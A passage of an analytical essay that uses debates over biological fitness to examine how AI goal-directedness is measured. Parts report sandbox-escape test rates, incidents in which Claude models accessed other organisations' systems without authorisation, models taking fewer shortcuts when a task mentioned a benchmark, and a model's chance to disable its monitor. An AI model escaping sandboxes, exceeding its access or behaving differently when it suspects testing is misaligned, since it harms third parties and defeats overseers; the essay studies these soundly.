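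The cows from Sober's example show how. The coin-tossing cows average two calves with a variance of 1. Suppose a steadier type has two calves nine times in ten and one calf otherwise, which gives a mean of 1.9 and a variance of 0.09. In a herd of 100, Gillespie's formula gives the coin-tossers a fitness of 1.99 and the steadier cows 1.90. Now suppose someone draws lines on a map that divide the pasture into 25 fields of four cows. In each field, the coin-tossers have a fitness of 1.75 and the steadier cows 1.88. The cows themselves are unchanged, but the steadier type is fitter in every field and less fit in the herd as a whole.

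Walsh concluded that trait fitness is a statistical summary of a population. Jun Otsuka and three colleagues replied in 2011 that he had misused both models. In their view, N in Gillespie's formula has a real biological meaning, so a biologist can't change it by drawing lines on a map. They also argued that Walsh had confused ordinary probabilities with Pearl's causal probabilities, which concern what would happen if someone intervened.

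The cows' reversal counts against treating the number from Gillespie's formula as a cause, but it doesn't show that the cows' own tendencies have no effects, since the lines on the map don't change those tendencies. Similarly, models A and B can have stable tendencies in each kind of task while their overall ranking depends on the mixture of tasks.

### Three per cent of what?

In November 2026, Anthropic released figures on how often its models used files or credentials from outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent. The figures probably come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's detailed report on the model. Mowshowitz notes that the card has a section on sandbox escapes.

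*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test in which a model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The escape rates in this test are not rates for ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes.

The figure of 3.1 per cent doesn't match Siren's published results. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 26 environments, and that newer models reached outside their sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. The 3.1 per cent may come from another version of the test, or it may count something between reaching outside and misuse. For example, a model that lists the files outside its sandbox has reached outside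 it, but hasn't yet used a password it found there. The rate therefore depends on both the scenarios included and the behaviour counted.

If all three models faced the same scenarios, a different mixture of tasks can't explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent. The fall is then good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less disposed than Mythos 5 to use outside files and credentials in this kind of situation, unless the newer model behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent means very little, because Anthropic would need to run each model about 120,000 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

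To predict what will happen in ordinary use, a developer also needs to know how often ordinary tasks resemble the test. If one task in a thousand combined a weak sandbox with something useful outside it, and the model behaved as it did in the test, a rate of 3.1 per cent would mean about three cases per 100,000 tasks. If one task in ten had both features, there would be about 300.

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how much the choice of class can matter. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, it searched about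 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of about one per 120 million.

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but it describes almost the same incidents. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the internet. The rate among runs with that mistake is probably far higher than one in 47,000, and that is the rate someone building a similar test should worry about.

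Such classes of cases can also disappear. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Such access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is. If later models cause fewer incidents in these tests, that may be partly because they have fewer opportunities.

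Developers can lower the rate in Siren without retraining the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. The measures they discuss include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. These instructions don't change the weights, so the lower rate describes the model together with its instructions. Someone who runs the same weights without them should expect the higher rate.

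## Which environments belong in the definition?

A dark moth is hard for birds to see on a sooty tree and easy to see on a clean one. Naturalists recorded Manchester's first black peppered moth in 1848, and by 1895, according to the charity Butterfly Conservation, 98 per cent of the city's peppered moths were black. Controls on air pollution in the mid-twentieth century reversed the advantage, and pale moths are now far more common again. A black moth's fitness therefore depends on where and when it lives. Definitions of fitness usually account for this by including a variable for the environment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, one organism is fitter than another "in E", where E is the environment, but the definition doesn't specify what E includes.

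### The problem of the reference environment

Abrams named this question the problem of the reference environment in 2009. A full answer has to specify which conditions count, over what area and period, and how probable each one is.

Suppose each moth settles on one tree for life. Dark moths survive with probability 0.7 on sooty trees and 0.3 on clean ones, and these probabilities are reversed for pale moths. In a wood where 60 per cent of the trees are sooty, a dark moth's overall chance of survival is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54, and a pale moth's is 0.46. If a biologist extends her study to the next valley, and only 30 per cent of the trees in the larger area are sooty, the chances become 0.42 and 0.58. Pale moths are now the fitter type, although only the boundary of the study area has changed.

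Abrams starts from choices that biologists already make about which types to compare, which organisms to treat as one population, and what period to study. He argues that these choices determine the "whole environment", which is the range of conditions that members of the population might meet during the period, with the probability of each. Whether selection is occurring is then a matter of fact. He gives a separate answer for questions about extinction, which matter more for long-term evolution.

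Biologists can divide the whole environment into "subenvironments", such as sooty and clean trees. If each organism spends its life in one of them, the overall fitness of type a is

F(a) = Σ F(a | E) × P(E)

where F(a | E) is the type's fitness in subenvironment E, P(E) is the probability of living there, and Σ adds up the results for all the subenvironments. The moth calculation used this formula.

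Abrams limits how finely biologists can divide the environment. He imagines a hawk that injures a house sparrow, which escapes into a pond, catches an infection there and dies because a landslide had left it with a poor diet. Natural selection can't respond to this exact series of events, because it will never happen again. Hawks, injuries and infections do affect selection, since sparrows meet them repeatedly. A subenvironment therefore matters to selection only if it has a significant probability of recurring. The probability required depends on the length of the period, the size of the advantage and the size of the population, since chance outweighs small advantages in small populations. Abrams leaves this threshold vague, and he lets researchers divide the environment to suit their questions as long as the subenvironments meet it.

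Biologists have disagreed in practice about which environments to include. In the 1950s, Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard in England and Maxime Lamotte in France argued about why colonies of the grove snail differ in colour. Both sides accepted that thrushes find it harder to spot snails that match the ground. Cain and Sheppard objected that Lamotte's large colonies covered several kinds of ground, so selection for pink shells in one place and yellow shells in another would cancel out in the totals. Lamotte answered that uniform ground was rare in France, and he tried to study colonies in every kind of environment.

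Millstein (2014), in *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, proposes that the population's boundaries should settle such disputes. She defines a population as the largest group of organisms of one species that mate, compete or cooperate with each other much more than with outsiders. If snails on pink ground interact with snails on yellow ground as much as with their own neighbours, they all form one population in one varied environment, and Lamotte was right to study it as a whole. If they mostly interact with their neighbours, each patch has its own population, and both sides were right about different things. Her proposal gives biologists less freedom than Abrams's does, because they can find out which snails interact.

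### Can an organism's fitness change?

In 2006, Grant Ramsey proposed the concept of "block fitness", which depends on all the lives an organism could have lived, so nothing that happens during its actual life can change it. If the wind carries a dark moth from a sooty wood to a clean one, her block fitness stays the same, even though it seems natural to say that her fitness has fallen. The risk of being blown into a clean wood had already lowered her block fitness when she hatched. Pence and Ramsey's long-run formula later gave this idea a mathematical form.

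One reason to want fitness to be fixed is that if it changes, it can end up measuring luck. If the moth's fitness falls when she reaches the clean wood, it should fall again when a bird comes near, and be almost zero just before the bird eats her. Her fitness would then barely differ from her realised fitness.

Biologists often let fitness vary. Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness: static or dynamic?*, give the example of Gouldian finches, some of which have red heads and some black. The red-headed birds are more aggressive and do well among black-headed ones. When red-headed birds become common, they become worse parents and lose much of their advantage. Biologists can predict such changes over a few generations if they let each type's fitness depend on how common it is. A measure of fitness that averages over an unlimited future is unlikely to match the differences that matter in the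 next hundred generations. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, argue that organisms and their environments depend on each other in ways that make long-term forecasts of fitness impossible.

Abrams looked for a compromise. Suppose birds of type A survive better than birds of type B if they find food rich in pigments called carotenoids, and worse if they don't. We can say that type A has one fitness with such food and another without it, and that neither ever changes, rather than saying that a bird's fitness rises when it finds the food. Similarly, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, but the relation between pressure and boiling point is the same in both places.

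### Two biologists and one population

Takacs and Bourrat argue that this compromise leads to conflicting verdicts. In their model, half of the habitat is rich in nutrients and half is poor, and organisms end up in either half at random. Five individuals of each type, A and B, live in each half. In the rich half, the A individuals have 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11 offspring and the B individuals have 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7. In the poor half, the numbers are swapped.

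| Average number of offspring | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich half | 10 | 6 |
| Poor half | 6 | 10 |
| Whole habitat | 8 | 8 |

A biologist who treats the halves as separate environments will conclude that selection strongly favours A in one and B in the other, while one who treats the habitat as a single environment will find no selection, because the types have the same average and variance. Both descriptions meet Abrams's conditions, since each half is common enough to recur and neither type is more likely to end up in the rich half. But Takacs and Bourrat think a trait in an actual population is either adaptive or not, however we describe its surroundings.

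Takacs and Bourrat also see no good place to stop dividing the environment, since another condition, such as shade, might explain why some A individuals in the rich half had 9 offspring and others had 11. As with ever narrower reference classes, each organism could end up in an environment of its own. Abrams could reply that the correct description includes both halves and their probabilities. Takacs and Bourrat answer that what the description must include depends on the period, since a type might live only in rich places for a hundred generations but in both kinds of place over ten thousand. As the description includes more, conditional fitness turns into block fitness.

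The two verdicts conflict less than Takacs and Bourrat suggest, because "Is there selection here?" combines several questions that have different answers. Both biologists can accept every number in the table and agree that neither type is spreading through the habitat as a whole. If the young scatter at random, each half will start the next generation with equal numbers of A and B. If they stay where they were born, A's share of the rich half will rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent after one generation and to about 74 per cent after two.

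The finer description is also more useful. If rich ground spreads to 70 per cent of the habitat, we can predict from the finer description that A will average 8.8 offspring and B 7.2. We couldn't predict this if we knew only that both types average 8. We can calculate the overall averages from the separate ones and their probabilities, but we can't recover the separate averages from the overall ones. Takacs and Bourrat are right, though, that the model doesn't determine how finely to divide the environment.

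### The mouse that always goes left

A similar problem affects maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Suppose one mouse always goes left and pays no attention to cheese, while another goes to the cheese nine times in ten, whichever side it is on. Their scores for the goal of getting cheese depend on how often the cheese is on the left:

| Cheese on the left | Mouse that always goes left | Mouse that follows the cheese |
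|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, the two mice get the same score, because each gets the cheese nine times in ten. When it is always on the left, the mouse that ignores cheese scores higher. In the bottom row, that mouse earns its score by reliably missing the cheese.

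As a remedy, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes changing the environment, which could expose spurious goals. These goals predict behaviour well only because they happen to correlate with the true goal. Here, moving the cheese changes the first mouse's score but not the second's.

A researcher who considers more than one goal may not need to change the environment. The first mouse scores 0.69 in every row for the goal of being on the left, so this goal explains its behaviour better than cheese does in every row but the top one. Even a few trials with the cheese on the right help to distinguish the two goals. If the cheese is on the right in two trials out of a hundred, a record of going left every time is about 18,000 times more probable for a mouse that reliably seeks the left than for one that seeks cheese and succeeds 98 per cent of the time. But if the cheese is always on the left,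 the two goals fit equally well, however long the researcher watches.

The best-known real case of this kind is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. The researchers called this "goal misgeneralisation": a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. The agents ignored the coin less often if its position had varied in even a small share of the training levels.

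In another of their games, agents had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues found in 2026 that a language model sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing. The cause is less clear for the language model, because it learned from a huge amount of text in which keys are usually worth having, and nobody designed its training to link keys with success.

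A system's own choices can also change which conditions it meets. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move can take them to different parts of the environment. Abrams describes a similar effect in plants. If the wind carries one type's seeds farther, that type will grow in different soils, and this can make it fitter overall even if its rival does better in every soil. So the definition's probabilities may depend partly on the system it is supposed to describe.

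### Training, deployment, everything or a stated range

Training environments are the easiest to use because the developer has records of them. But if they alone define an AI system's goals, the CoinRun agent was directed at the coin as much as at the end of the level, and its behavior when the coin was moved could not show otherwise. Developers want to know a system's goals mostly because they expect its environment to change.

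The conditions of deployment matter more to the people the system affects, but nobody knows them fully before release, and they change as customers find new uses. Including them in the definition also makes a system's goals depend on things that have nothing to do with the system. Suppose a laboratory where the cheese is usually on the left sells the left-going mouse to a laboratory where the cheese is on each side equally often. The mouse's score for seeking cheese falls from 0.37 to 0, though the mouse has not changed. The score of 0 would still help the new owner predict how much cheese the mouse will get.

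Including all possible conditions, as block fitness does, would avoid such changes, but we would need a probability for every situation a system could ever face, and we have no obvious way to assign those probabilities. If we instead ask whether the system would pursue an outcome in at least one possible situation, nearly every capable language model has nearly every goal, since someone could tell it to play a character with that goal.

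The remaining option is to state a range of environments. For example, a researcher might say that a mouse seeks cheese in a lit room when the cheese is on the left between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. She could then report the lowest score in that range, counting avoidance as negative. The lowest score is 0.37 for the mouse that follows the cheese and −0.37 for the one that always goes left. Unlike an average, this method doesn't require her to know how probable each arrangement is. However, the lowest score can depend on a single odd case, so she has to choose the range carefully.

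A claim limited to a stated range of environments doesn't cover conditions outside it, and a researcher could choose the range after the tests to get a flattering result. Two researchers with different ranges may also disagree about whether the same system has a goal, much as the biologists Takacs and Bourrat describe disagree about selection. Even so, stating a range seems the best option. Chemists say that salt is soluble in water, and this is consistent with its not dissolving in oil. Researchers can prevent most abuse by publishing the range before they run the tests.

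Anyone measuring goal-directedness must also decide how finely to describe the outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that a score may depend on whether the outcome has two possible values or many, so a mouse could score differently for "cheese" and for "cheddar". Bourrat, in *Natural selection and the reference grain problem*, finds a similar difficulty in biology, where one common definition of fitness depends on how we describe the types that parents pass on.

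Biologists' ways of limiting the environment are only partly useful here. Millstein's test gives no boundary because copies of an AI model don't mate or compete for food. Abrams leaves out circumstances that will never recur, since selection can't respond to them. A developer can't always leave them out, because what a model does with its one chance to disable the system that monitors it matters even if the chance never comes again. The developer should therefore include some situations because of the harm they could lead to, however rare they are.

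### One changeable goal or several?

Many AI systems pursue whatever a user asks for. A robot might, for example, choose between a red box and a blue one. Its owner asks for red half of the time and blue the other half, and the robot always obeys. Because it chooses each colour equally often, its MEG score is zero both for getting red boxes and for getting blue ones. For the goal of getting the box its owner named, it has the highest possible score, 0.69. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore recommends including the instruction in the description of the goal. Otherwise the two halves of the robot's behaviour cancel out, just as the advantages of A and B did.

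We could also say that the robot has two goals and that the instruction switches between them. Any set of goals that depend on context can be rewritten as one conditional goal, so behaviour alone can't show which description is true. But a single goal is a better explanation if it predicts what happens in contexts nobody has tried. "Get the box the owner named" implies that the robot will choose a green box if its owner asks for one, while "Get red when told red, and blue when told blue" implies nothing about green.

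Researchers could apply the same test to Claude Fable 5.2, which took far fewer shortcuts in peralice's experiment when the task mentioned a benchmark. The model might have one goal, such as finishing the task without getting caught, or it might have two habits, with the word "benchmark" triggering the more careful one. A researcher could tell the model that the task is part of a benchmark but that nobody will check how it got its answers. The shortcuts should return if the model believes her and is trying not to get caught, but they should stay rare if it is responding to the word.

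When an AI system has memory, it can be unclear when a goal begins. Suppose an assistant keeps notes between conversations, and after a month of taking notes about one user's business, it starts recommending that business to everyone. On a block view, the assistant was already disposed on the first day to do this if it collected such notes. On a dynamic view, it acquired the goal during the month. A developer deciding whether to release the assistant needs the block view, because she has to consider everything its future notes might lead it to do. An engineer deciding whether to switch off this particular copy needs the dynamic view.

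The notes don't alter the assistant's weights, so the network with an empty memory would behave as it did on the first day. If the developer trains the network on those conversations, she changes the basis of its dispositions, and her earlier measurements may no longer apply even when its memory is empty.

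## Does a goal cause behaviour or only summarise it?

Further training changes a network's weights, and its behaviour changes as a result. The weights therefore help to cause the behaviour, but it is less clear that the network's goal does. "It wants the cheese" might only summarise many movements, just as "the average customer spends £12" summarises many purchases without causing any of them.

Philosophers of biology disagree about fitness in much the same way. Causalists hold that differences in fitness cause populations to change. Statisticalists hold that the fitness in population models only summarises changes that individual births and deaths cause.

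### Two investment funds

In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) set out one of the first versions of statisticalism. They distinguished "vernacular fitness", an organism's overall competitive advantage, from "predictive fitness", the expected growth rate of a gene or trait in a population model. In their view, predictive fitness does not cause a trait to spread, just as an investment's expected return does not cause the investment to grow.

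Matthen and Ariew illustrated selection with an investor who puts $100 into fund A, which grows by 6 per cent a year, and $100 into fund B, which grows by 2 per cent. At first her money grows by 4 per cent a year on average. After one year she has $106 in A and $102 in B, and the average rate is 4.04 per cent, because slightly more of her money is now in the faster fund. After forty years she has about $1,029 and $221, and the rate is 5.3 per cent. (They give $970 and $216, the amounts after 39 years.) Fund A now holds most of her money, but no process of selection moved any money. Each fund's growth had its own causes, and the rise in A's share and in the average rate follows arithmetically from the two growth rates.

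*Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, 2017) makes the same point with a drop of purple dye spreading through water. Suppose there are 100 dye molecules on the left of the glass and 20 on the right, and a tenth of those on each side happen to cross in the next second. Ten go right and two go left, so the dye spreads to the right. No force pushes it that way, since a molecule on the left was no more likely to cross than one on the right.

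Statisticalists accept that sharp eyesight or dark wings help to cause births and deaths, but they deny that selection is a further cause. Walsh and colleagues accept that a property of a whole group can sometimes be a cause, as when air pressure bursts a balloon. But the bursting is a separate event that the air molecules bring about. A trait's share of a population isn't separate from the births and deaths, because we can calculate it once we know who was born and who died.

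This is the best argument for statisticalism, but it applies better to realised fitness than to a propensity. A trait's new share follows from the actual births and deaths, which a propensity only makes more or less likely. Dark moths with a 0.6 chance of surviving may still do worse than pale moths with a 0.4 chance. Matthen and Ariew anticipated this reply and said that even if predictive fitness is a propensity, explaining a propensity to grow is scientifically the same task as explaining the expected growth. An economist, for example, would explain both by citing profits and dividends.

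### Is a moth like a molecule?

Matthen and Ariew compared natural selection with thermodynamics, where quantities such as temperature and entropy describe huge collections of particles. Rosenberg and Bouchard (2005), in *Matthen and Ariew’s obituary for fitness*, reply that the comparison fails. A single particle has no entropy, because the entropy of a gas depends on how its particles are distributed, but one moth can be fitter than another. On their account, we get the difference in fitness between two populations by averaging such comparisons between individuals.

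They also argue that to test claims about selection, biologists need evidence of how well individual organisms are suited to their surroundings, because offspring counts alone can't distinguish selection from chance. This is a strong argument for keeping vernacular fitness in biology, but it doesn't show that the number in a population model is a cause. Rosenberg and Bouchard agree that it isn't, and regard it as a measure of fitness that biologists often choose only after seeing the data.

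The two sides also disagree about chance. Matthen and Ariew say that if a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, the explanation is the same as for two heads and two tails: the coin and the way it was tossed. They conclude that drift isn't a force that sometimes overcomes selection. Rosenberg and Bouchard answer that a better explanation would include the exact speed and angle of each toss. That would explain why these four tosses came up heads, but not why about one in sixteen runs of four tosses comes up all heads. Biologists usually want the second kind of explanation, though someone studying the history of one small population may want the first.

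Walsh and colleagues deny that a trait's fitness is an average over individuals, since a type's growth rate can depend on factors such as the age at which its members breed or the size of the population. They go further and argue that two populations could be alike in every causal property of their members and still differ in trait fitness, just as a fair coin and a biased one can both land heads five times in ten. But the coins differ physically, because one is weighted. The example shows that things with different propensities can produce the same results, as defenders of the propensity interpretation also say.

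Population size is the harder case, because Gillespie's formula for fitness includes it. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a recent causalist article, argues that including it is a mistake about percentages. If a jar holds 90 pennies and 10 dimes, and someone adds one of each every day, the dimes' share rises from 10 to 36 per cent in 90 days. Losing a dime also changes the dimes' share by more than gaining one does. For the same reason, an organism with variable luck gains less from a good year than it loses from a bad one, and the effect is larger in a small population. According to the article, this is a non-causal effect of dilution and isn't part of fitness.

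That keeps fitness inside the organism, but biologists can no longer predict from fitness alone which type will become more common. They also have to add the effect of dilution. Pence and Ramsey believe that their long-run formula, which doesn't include population size, weakens one of the main motives for statisticalism. In *Is Organismic Fitness at the Basis of Evolutionary Theory?* (2015), they add that the fitness of organisms underlies both the explanations and the measures that biologists use.

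### Dyeing the moths

Suppose a biologist dyes half of the pale moths in a sooty wood dark, and the dyed moths' chance of surviving the summer rises from 0.4 to 0.6. According to the interventionist theory of causation, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second or its probability, so wing colour is a cause of survival. Mayne uses this theory to defend the propensity interpretation. He argues that changing the physical properties on which fitness depends would change the probabilities of different reproductive outcomes, so those properties cause reproductive outcomes.

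This helps to answer an objection from Suárez, who thinks that "fitness" refers to three things:

- the physical properties that give an organism its dispositions
- the probabilities of its leaving various numbers of offspring
- the numbers that organisms actually leave

Suárez objects that the propensity interpretation treats an organism's physical properties as causing its probabilities of having different numbers of offspring, when the probabilities depend on those properties without being a separate effect of them. The average height of people in a room depends on their individual heights in much the same way. Mayne replies that this misreads the view. On that view, the organism, with its body and surroundings, causes the offspring, and the probabilities describe how the two are connected.

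On Mayne's version, a causalist can say "the dark moths spread because they were fitter" without treating fitness as an extra force. The sentence is true if dark wings, or some other property on which their fitness depends, made the dark moths more likely to survive and reproduce. This doesn't refute statisticalism, since statisticalists already agree that wing colour affects survival. Some philosophers think that if the underlying property is the cause, we should drop fitness from the explanation. Mayne cites Jun Otsuka, who would keep fitness as a description and use the causal structure of the population as the explanation.

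Suárez's distinction also applies to AI, although he developed it for fitness:

| | Moth | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Wing colour, eyesight and so on | The weights and the computation they carry out |
| Probability | 0.6 chance of surviving the summer | 0.3 chance of taking a shortcut in a certain task |
| Observed frequency | Seven moths in ten survived | 28 shortcuts in 100 runs |

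Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) belongs in the middle row because researchers calculate it from the probabilities of a system's actions. Having a MEG of 0.37 nats doesn't cause a mouse to go to the cheese. If the mouse's goal causes its movements, the cause must be something in the top row.

### The view from behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require us to find that cause. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he imagined a Martian who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth but has no concept of belief or desire. A woman learns by phone that her husband will soon be home with his boss for dinner, so she tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this only by an enormous calculation, and he can't understand how the human did it so easily. He also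 misses the real fact that the same arrival would have followed from countless different movements of particles, as long as the husband had the same plan.

Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI safety, gave a more practical argument for defining goal-directedness by behaviour. We mainly want to know whether an AI system will be safe and useful, and that depends only on what it does. If two systems behaved identically but one counted as more goal-directed, the concept would not help us predict what we care about. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* lists five features that Shimi found in earlier writing on the subject. Researchers should consider only a limited range of goals, and assuming that the system has a goal should help explain its behaviour. The system should also adapt when its surroundings change, consider the long term and achieve its goal efficiently.

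Shimi later acknowledged a gap in his argument. A car's safety on the road depends only on how it moves, but a mechanic can predict how it will move by inspecting the brakes. Similarly, a goal could be an internal cause that affects safety through behaviour. Knowing the goal would then help us predict whether the system is safe, even if two systems could sometimes behave alike for different reasons. Shimi still preferred a behavioural definition, though he said he had no conclusive argument for it.

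### In the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* draws a more radical conclusion from Dennett's approach. If we attribute goals because doing so helps us predict behaviour, several attributions can be equally good, each in its own context. Measuring goal-directedness then means measuring how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives an example of two mice near some cheese. The second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese and has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To do so, it has to consider what the first mouse expects it to do, and the first mouse faces the same problem. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. The paper recommends putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watching what they do,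 without first deciding what their goals are.

However, the first mouse may be bluffing whether or not anyone can work it out, because a calculation can have a correct answer even if nobody can carry it out in practice. In "True Believers", Dennett called belief an objective phenomenon, though one that we can detect only by adopting a certain strategy for prediction, so his view doesn't imply that goals depend on the observer. The human's prediction about the car could have been wrong, and the Martian could have checked it.

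David Abel and colleagues defended a milder position in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They took four features that philosophers had proposed as essential to an agent and argued that each depends on a choice of reference frame:

- An agent has a boundary. Whether a thermostat includes its heater depends on where we draw the line.
- It is the source of its own actions. Where an action starts depends on which causes we include.
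- It has a goal. Almost anything has some goal unless we have a rule for excluding trivial ones.
- It adapts. A language model that follows a new instruction has adapted if we look only at its change in behaviour. If we treat it as a fixed rule that turns instructions into actions, it hasn't changed.

Statisticalists say something similar about selection. Walsh and colleagues describe a population of ten H and ten T individuals. In warm years each H has six offspring and each T has four, and in cool years the numbers are reversed. After six warm years and two cool ones, H makes up about 84 per cent of the population. A biologist who models each year separately will attribute H's increase to selection. Another, who assumes that warm and cool years are equally likely in the long run, will say that the types are equally fit and that H increased by drift, because there happened to be more warm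 years. Walsh and colleagues conclude that whether a population is undergoing selection or drift depends on the model we use.

But a property can be relative to a frame without being relative to an observer. A train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and is at rest relative to her seat. Anyone can measure both speeds, and they don't conflict. Similarly, both biologists can agree that H does better in warm years. So if a researcher states which system, outcome and set of alternatives she means, her claim about the system's goal can be as objective as a claim about speed. She still has to justify her choice of frame, because some frames lead to useless predictions.

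### A goal that someone could find

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives a mechanistic definition of goal-directedness. Roughly, a system is goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that searches for ways to achieve it. Behaviour alone may not show whether a system works this way, because a program that gets through mazes might be searching through possible paths or following a good set of rules of thumb.

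The definition is attractive to developers because, if the goal is a separate part of the system, they might find it before it leads to harm. The definition also makes the causal claim easy to understand, because changing that part would change what the system does.

Behaviour can still be good evidence of a mechanism. Suppose a building has 20 doors, each open or closed, which gives over a million arrangements. A small network would not have room to store a separate route for each. If it finds the shortest route in nearly all of them, it must be using something more compact, though not necessarily a search. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves open whether systems that reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments must have an explicit goal inside them.

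*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* doubts that researchers will find one. Different systems can pursue cheese by different mechanisms, and a single system may have several. A mouse may also look for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, so part of what makes its goal *cheese* lies outside its head. The paper also cites research by El-Gaby and colleagues suggesting that mice can navigate a task by tracking their progress through it, without representing the goal itself.

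It also reports an experiment in which researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second classifier did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion is too strong. The weights determine which task a network can do, so the information must be there, and anyone could recover it by running the network on examples of both tasks. The experiment shows only that this kind of classifier couldn't read it from a list of weights. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language model's activations, the values it computes while running.

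### Moving the cheese inside the network

A classifier can succeed by detecting information that the network doesn't use. To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes, as the biologist did by dyeing the moths.

Ulisse Mini and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels (sets of activations laid out like a map) that tracked where the cheese was. They could often draw the mouse to another place by raising the activation at that point on one of these maps, without changing the maze. Their control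 was limited, partly because the network held information about the cheese's location in several places and partly because the mouse was also drawn to the corner.

Another experiment involved plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make a level impossible. Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. For each square, they trained simple classifiers to answer two questions from the network's activations:

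- From which of the four directions will the player next step onto this square, if at all?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off it, if at all?

The answers for all the squares together formed a plan, which the network extended and revised as it ran. The researchers then altered the activations to represent a different plan, such as one that took a longer route than necessary. The network usually carried out the new plan. It also became able to plan at about the same point in training as it began to do better when given extra time to compute.

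In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot. Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they put in a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words of the line changed as well, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose them.

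In each of these experiments, the researchers changed the top row of the table and saw the frequencies in the bottom row change. This is much better evidence for an internal cause than a behavioural score could provide. But each result concerns one network and a narrow task. An edit can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own, so the edited behaviour may not reveal how the network normally works.

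In the maze experiment, the researchers could move the network's representation of where the cheese is, but it's less clear how the network finds its way there. The Sokoban network has plans and a way of improving them, but its goal of getting boxes onto marked squares may not be stored separately, since the weights could simply produce plans that tend to achieve it.

### The germ and the chimpanzee

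Like Sober's cockroach and zebra, the fittest germ in a hospital and the fittest chimpanzee in a forest share no physical trait that makes them fit. Biologists still consider both fit and accept that their fitness has physical causes. Matthen and Ariew point out that force, similarly, can come from mass, electric charge or a collision.

A definition that required a separate goal and a search process would give odd results for AI. It might exclude the Sokoban network, which plans many moves ahead, if nobody could separate its goal from the rest of its weights. A thermostat would come closer to having a separate goal, because its goal is set on a dial that anyone can change. It would meet the search requirement only if turning a heater on and off counts as searching.

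A supporter of the mechanistic definition could reply that knowing a system's mechanism lets us predict what it will do in new conditions. For example, a robot that follows a stored list of routes may behave just like one that plans, until someone builds a new wall. But these two robots have different dispositions, and a behavioural definition can distinguish them if its range of conditions includes new walls. Knowing the mechanism helps a researcher discover this difference without testing the robots with every possible wall.

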